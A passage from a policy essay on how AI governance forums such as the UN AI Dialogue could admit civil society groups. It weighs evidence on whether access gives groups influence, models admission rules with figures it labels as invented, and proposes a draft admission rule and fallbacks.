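Survey experiments also tell respondents who took part, whereas most citizens have never heard of the UN's AI Dialogue and won't notice who attends. Nonstate groups do notice, and they seem harder to please. Hanegraaff and Poletti point to studies in which these groups did not regard more open international organisations as more legitimate. One explanation is that they know how little some kinds of access are worth.

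### Is access only window dressing?

Sceptics can use the same experiments to argue that governments gain public support by admitting NGOs even if they ignore what the NGOs say. Robert O'Brien and colleagues made a similar argument in 2000 about the World Bank, the IMF and the WTO, writing that these institutions wanted to reform while "blunting opposition through coopting hostile groups" (quoted in Tallberg and colleagues' study of openness). Participation can also take money from other work, since a union that pays for flights to New York has less to spend on organising workers in Nairobi.

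Sceptics add that outside pressure often works better, as it seems to have done against the sale of .org.

Tallberg and colleagues reply that if access were merely symbolic, it would not predict influence so consistently at all five organisations they surveyed. They also found no clear benefit from campaigning through the media or protests. At the three regional bodies, groups that campaigned more reported somewhat less influence, though this result weakened once the researchers allowed for the stage of policymaking and the subject. A French diplomat told them that a loud message is useless if it can't fit into the diplomatic process.

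This reply doesn't settle the question. Groups may campaign because they lack access, which would also explain their low influence. Diplomats are often the targets of campaigns, so they are not the best judges of whether campaigns work. The survey also covered influence within an international body, so it could easily miss a campaign that changed a government's instructions at home.

The two strategies also support each other, and many groups use both. A campaigner inside the building can tell colleagues outside which government is blocking a clause, and pressure at home can make that government's delegates more willing to talk.

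The sceptics' argument is strongest for forums that admit groups to speeches but draft the text elsewhere, and weaker where governments need something only the groups can supply. For example, a government that wants to know how subcontractors treat data labellers has few better sources than the labellers.

Bernauer and Gampfer's results also suggest that groups gain some bargaining power once admitted, because the public dislikes their exclusion. A large coalition might embarrass the hosts of the AI Dialogue by threatening to walk out, but a small union leaving a meeting of 1,000 organisations would probably go unnoticed.

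### Records a forum should keep

A forum that allocates places by lottery could test whether attending helps much better than any of these studies. Winners and losers would be similar on average, so governments would already agree with about the same share of each group's proposals. If significantly more of the winners' proposals reached the final text, attending probably helped.

The test needs many groups. Suppose 2,500 groups each submit one proposal and draw lots for 2,000 places. If 15% of the winners' proposals match something in the text, compared with 10% of the losers', chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 250 tries. With 250 groups and 200 places, chance would produce it more than a third of the time, so a small forum would have to combine several sessions. The calculation treats each proposal as independent, but many groups will ask for the same things. Winners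 may also argue for losers' ideas, which would make attendance look less useful than it is.

With or without a lottery, a forum should keep:

- every application, with its dates, the decision and the reasons, including refusals (the WTO's secretariat kept no full record of these)
- the names of admitted groups that did not come, and why
- each group's main proposals, submitted before the first draft
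- every draft, with its date and the source of any wording that came from outside
- a list of drafters' meetings with outside groups, and what each group asked for
- a short reason for accepting or rejecting each major proposal

Tracing every proposal would take too long. If each of the UN Dialogue's 1,532 written submissions contained five proposals and each proposal took ten minutes to check, the total would be nearly 1,300 hours. A random sample of 200 submissions would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time. Staff could keep the names of groups at risk confidential and share them with independent researchers who agree to do the same.

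## Comparing admission rules on one pool of applicants

This example uses invented numbers because no AI forum has published the records needed to compare admission rules fairly. A forum has 300 places, one per organisation, and 1,000 organisations apply. The example counts a data labellers' union in Nairobi as an affected people's organisation, not as a group from a poorer country.

| Type of applicant (all figures invented) | Applicants | With consultative status | Attendance rate |
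| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy groups from rich countries | 500 | 300 | 90% |
| Industry associations | 200 | 100 | 95% |
| Groups from poorer countries | 250 | 60 | 50% |
| Affected people's organisations | 50 | 5 | 40% |

The organisers consider three rules. They could divide the places among the types of group in proportion to how many of each applied, do the same but only among the 465 groups with ECOSOC consultative status, or give each type an equal quota of 75. Only 50 affected people's organisations applied, so under equal quotas all of them get in and the other three types share the remaining 250 places.

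The next table shows how many groups of each type attend, out of those with a place. Rounding explains small differences in the totals.

| Rule | Rich-country policy groups | Industry | Poorer countries | Affected people | Empty places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to applicants | 135 of 150 | 57 of 60 | 38 of 75 | 6 of 15 | 64 |
| Consultative status required | 174 of 194 | 61 of 64 | 19 of 39 | 1 of 3 | 44 |
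| Equal quotas | 75 of 83 | 79 of 83 | 42 of 83 | 20 of 50 | 84 |

Equal quotas bring in the largest number of affected people's organisations, but they also raise industry's share of attendees from 24% to 37%. To avoid this, an organiser could reserve 50 places for affected people's organisations and share out the other 250 in proportion to applicants. The same 20 affected people's organisations would attend, and industry's share would be 23%.

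Equal quotas also leave the most places empty, because they favour the groups that find it hardest to travel. A waiting list would fill those places, but only with other types of group, since every affected people's organisation already has a place. Affected people's share of those attending would then fall from 9% to 7%.

### What paid travel would change

Suppose the forum pays for travel for the last two types, and 80% of those with places then attend. The number of affected people's organisations attending doubles under every rule. It rises from six to 12 if places are allocated in proportion to applicants, from 20 to 40 under equal quotas, and from about one to about three if the forum requires consultative status. Under the same three rules, attendance from poorer countries rises from 38 to 60, from 42 to 67 and from 19 to 31, respectively.

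Bringing 40 organisations of affected people at $3,000 a trip would cost $120,000. Twenty of them would have come anyway, so each additional one costs $6,000, unless the organisers can tell which groups need the money and fund only those.

Visa refusals could cancel much of the gain. In 2024, Europe's Schengen countries, which include Switzerland, refused 45% to 63% of visa applicants from Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, Senegal, Nigeria and Ghana, according to Africanews' *Visa denied African travellers hit hard by soaring Schengen rejections* (2025). ABC News' *Even when Africans want to visit Europe legally, rejection rates are high* puts the 2022 rate for applicants living in the United States at 4%. These figures include tourists, and delegates with a UN invitation may do better. But if consulates refused half of the funded delegates, equal quotas would bring at most 25 affected people's organisations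 to Geneva, five more than with no funding.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from places in proportion to applicants and no paid travel, and changes one thing in each row.

| Change | Affected people's organisations attending |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 |
| Forum requires consultative status | 1 |
| Governments veto half of them and nobody else | 3 |
| Industry sets up 200 more applicants | 5 |
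| Twice as many affected people's organisations apply | 11 |
| Forum has twice as many places | 12 |
| Forum pays for travel | 12 |
| Forum uses equal quotas | 20 |

The requirement for consultative status does the most harm, and equal quotas do the most good. Outreach to new groups helps almost as much as doubling the size of the venue, and is probably much cheaper.

Each result is the product of four numbers. In the first row, 50 groups apply, all are eligible, 30% get a place and 40% of those attend, so six attend. A loss at an early stage limits every later one. When the forum requires consultative status, only five affected people's organisations remain eligible, so quotas and travel funding cannot raise their attendance above five.

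That result depends heavily on the invented figure of five. If 24 of the 50 had consultative status, the requirement would not change their number of places.

### Real data to replace the invented figures

The UN could replace the example's first column with data from its own files, because every group that wanted to attend the Geneva session of the AI Dialogue had to request registration. Someone would have to sort the requests by type, since the registration categories did not separate affected people's organisations from other groups.

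The climate convention's published regional figures are a partial substitute. UNFCCC's *Information on past sessions and regional distribution of observer organizations* (2023) puts 66% of all admitted organisations in the Western group. It also reports that Western applicants succeeded more often than others between 2012 and 2022. The pattern did not hold every year. In 2022, when the conference was in Egypt, African groups made up 27% of applicants and 32% of those admitted. But regional figures are a poor guide to which types of group are admitted, since a think tank and a labellers' union can come from the same region.

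In *The Nature and Degree of NGO Interaction with the United Nations*, Mowell (2025) calculated from older data that 61% of NGOs with consultative status are based in developed regions. Among status holders in the example, policy groups from rich countries outnumber groups from poorer ones by five to one, so the example may exaggerate the harm to poorer countries. Mowell's figures don't separate out affected people's organisations, so an AI forum would have to get that information from its own applicants.

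Mowell also surveyed a random sample of NGOs with consultative status and found that 47 of the 62 that replied had attended at least one UN event since 2005. Only 14% of the sample replied, and several inactive groups told Mowell they had nothing to report, so the true share is probably lower. An attendance rate of 90% for a single session would therefore be too high for groups admitted years ago, but may be reasonable for groups that have just applied.

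The best source for attendance would be the climate convention's registration system. UNFCCC's *Statistics on Participation and in-session engagement* lists four stages, the last of which is collecting a badge, after organisations have confirmed their delegates. Comparing confirmed names with collected badges would give an attendance rate for each type of group. Comparing the rates of groups with and without travel grants would give a first estimate of how much the grants raise attendance, though groups that win grants may also be keener to come.

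### A draft admission rule

An AI forum could adopt a rule like this one, which fits on a page:

1. Any organisation that has operated for a year may apply if it works on AI or if AI affects its members. It may offer publications, membership figures or members' testimony as evidence. It does not need consultative status or government registration. A nonprofit that companies created or control counts as industry.
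2. Staff publish each applicant's name on arrival and decide within six months, using only these criteria. They give written reasons for every refusal. If they miss the deadline, the applicant gains admission.
3. A government may object in the first three months, with published reasons based on the criteria. The applicant has a month to reply. Governments then hold one vote on all the contested applicants that staff have found eligible. These applicants gain admission unless a majority of the governments voting upholds the objections.
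4. The forum reserves a sixth of its places for affected people's organisations. Affected people must run such an organisation and make up a clear majority of its members, and no company or government may control it. The forum divides the other places among constituencies in proportion to applicants, and draws lots within each constituency six months before the session.
5. The forum pays for travel, visas, accommodation and interpretation for one delegate from each organisation that has a reserved place and cannot afford to come. The organisation chooses the delegate.
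6. Every organisation publishes its funding from AI companies over the last two years and says who paid for its delegates' travel. Guests on government badges must do the same. Staff keep the names of other donors confidential.
7. An organisation that staff refuse or remove may appeal within a month to a panel of independent experts and people from admitted groups. The panel decides within two months and publishes its reasons.

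In the example, this rule would admit 40 organisations of affected people to a room of about 241. The process takes roughly a year from application to session, so the organisers would have to shorten every deadline to use it in New York in May 2027.

### Objections and fallbacks

Companies can capture places under these criteria. A company can create a nonprofit, wait a year and apply, and staff may never discover who controls it. If industry added 200 such groups to the example, its places would rise from 60 to 100 under the proportional rule. Companies do seem to respond to such opportunities. Fossil fuel companies' share of attendees at the yearly climate conference more than tripled between 2015 and 2024, according to McGinnis, although stricter disclosure from 2023 probably explains part of the rise. A forum without the staff to investigate could ask each applicant to sign a statement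 that no company controls it, and expel any that lied, which would deter some front groups but would not catch careful ones.

Admission by default has a similar weakness, because anyone who floods the staff with applications can get groups in unchecked. The case for a deadline is that governments and officials can otherwise delay indefinitely. In March 2026, 125 organisations joined an open letter about such delays at ECOSOC, according to the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs' *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026).

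The Council of Europe has a safer version of default admission. Its staff examine each international NGO first, and their decision takes effect after 60 days unless one of the Council's political bodies objects on the basis of the published conditions. This stops governments from delaying by saying nothing, but it doesn't force the staff to decide. A forum concerned about unchecked groups could limit default admission to one session, as UNFCCC (2025) proposed for the 17 Brazilian groups.

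Written reasons also help outsiders spot a bad criterion. The Council of Europe's *Implementation of Committee of Ministers' Resolution (2016)3 on participatory status* (2017) lists nine refusals, seven of them at least partly because the applicant had no working relations with the organisation. The refused applicants included the International Trade Union Confederation and the European Deaf Blind Network. A rule that admits only groups the staff already work with will exclude most newcomers, so the draft omits it.

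Governments may leave a forum if other members can outvote them on whom to admit. Russia stayed after losing such a vote on a youth meeting in 2025, but AI matters more to most governments. It may help to remind them that admitted groups don't get a vote. The UN Committee on World Food Security says civil society and business groups can speak in its plenary and submit formal proposals, but only member states can vote. It has 126 member countries, so many governments evidently accept this arrangement. If governments still refuse a majority vote on admission, the forum could require 20 of them to object together to block an applicant. This would prevent one government from keeping an applicant out alone, but a large bloc could still do so.

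Reserved places give people a reason to falsely claim to speak for those affected. Suppose companies in the example set up 50 fake users' associations, which pass as genuine and attend as reliably as industry does. These would get half of the 50 reserved places. Of the groups that attended in those places, 24 would be fake and only 10 real.

The draft's test comes from the disability movement, which has long had to deal with charities that speak for disabled people without including them. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 7* (2018), says that disabled people must run their own organisations and form a clear majority of the members. It also recognises some organisations of relatives, such as those for families of people with dementia who want their support. An AI forum might need a similar exception for parents of children harmed by chatbots.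 The draft also requires independence from companies, because the majority test alone would admit a labellers' association set up by an outsourcing company.

Business groups have a different complaint about reserved places. Civil society takes part in the food security committee through a separate body, the Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism (CSIPM), which exists to give a particular voice to the people most affected by hunger. Smallholder farmers hold four seats on its coordinating committee, while herders, fishers, indigenous peoples and consumers hold two each (CSIPM, 2026). CSIPM reports that it brought more than 130 delegates from 98 organisations to the October 2026 session. Its business counterpart, the Private Sector Mechanism, wants as many seats as civil society on the advisory group because its own members are so varied (*Role and Composition of the CFS Advisory Group*).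 Under the draft rule, industry would have little reason to complain of being shut out, since it would get 53 places in the example and affected people's organisations would get 50.

A forum that cannot agree on reserved places could publish a target instead. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed "explicit balance targets" so that the Dialogue would reflect the people AI governs as well as those who build it. A target does not create places by itself, but organisers have to count participants to measure progress against it, and campaigners can cite any published shortfall.

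Travel funding is a yearly expense, and donors may want to choose who gets it. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's fellowship for the Geneva session covered flights, local transport, up to three nights' accommodation and help with accreditation, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. That is about what a delegate needs for a two-day meeting, apart from interpretation and lost wages. If $120,000 is too much, the forum could pay for two delegates from each of eight constituencies, for $48,000 in total, and hold an online hearing for everyone else. It could also give delegates official help with visas, which costs little and which the civil society coalitions at the first Dialogue requested.

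A company can easily evade disclosure by giving money to a foundation that passes it on. Publishing amounts may also embarrass a small group that took one grant from an AI company, but not the company's own lobbyists. A weaker rule would let groups give the details to staff in confidence and publish only whether AI companies provided more than a tenth of their income. Readers would learn less, but more groups might answer honestly.

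An appeal panel costs money and delays decisions, and its members may protect their friends. The cost should be manageable. If staff refused 100 of the 1,000 applicants and half appealed, three panel members spending two hours on each case would need 300 hours. An amendment to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *How to prevent inappropriate restrictions on NGO activities in Europe?* (2016) called for an impartial appeal for NGOs that the Council refuses. A forum that can't afford a panel could ask an official who took no part in the first decision to review each refusal and publish the reasons.

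Organisers who have to bargain away some of these provisions can use the example to decide which to give up first. With the whole rule in place, 40 affected people's organisations attend. That falls to 20 without paid travel, or if a single-government veto blocks half of them, and to 12 without reserved places. If governments insist on consultative status, only four attend, even with reserved places and paid travel, so that is the last point to concede.
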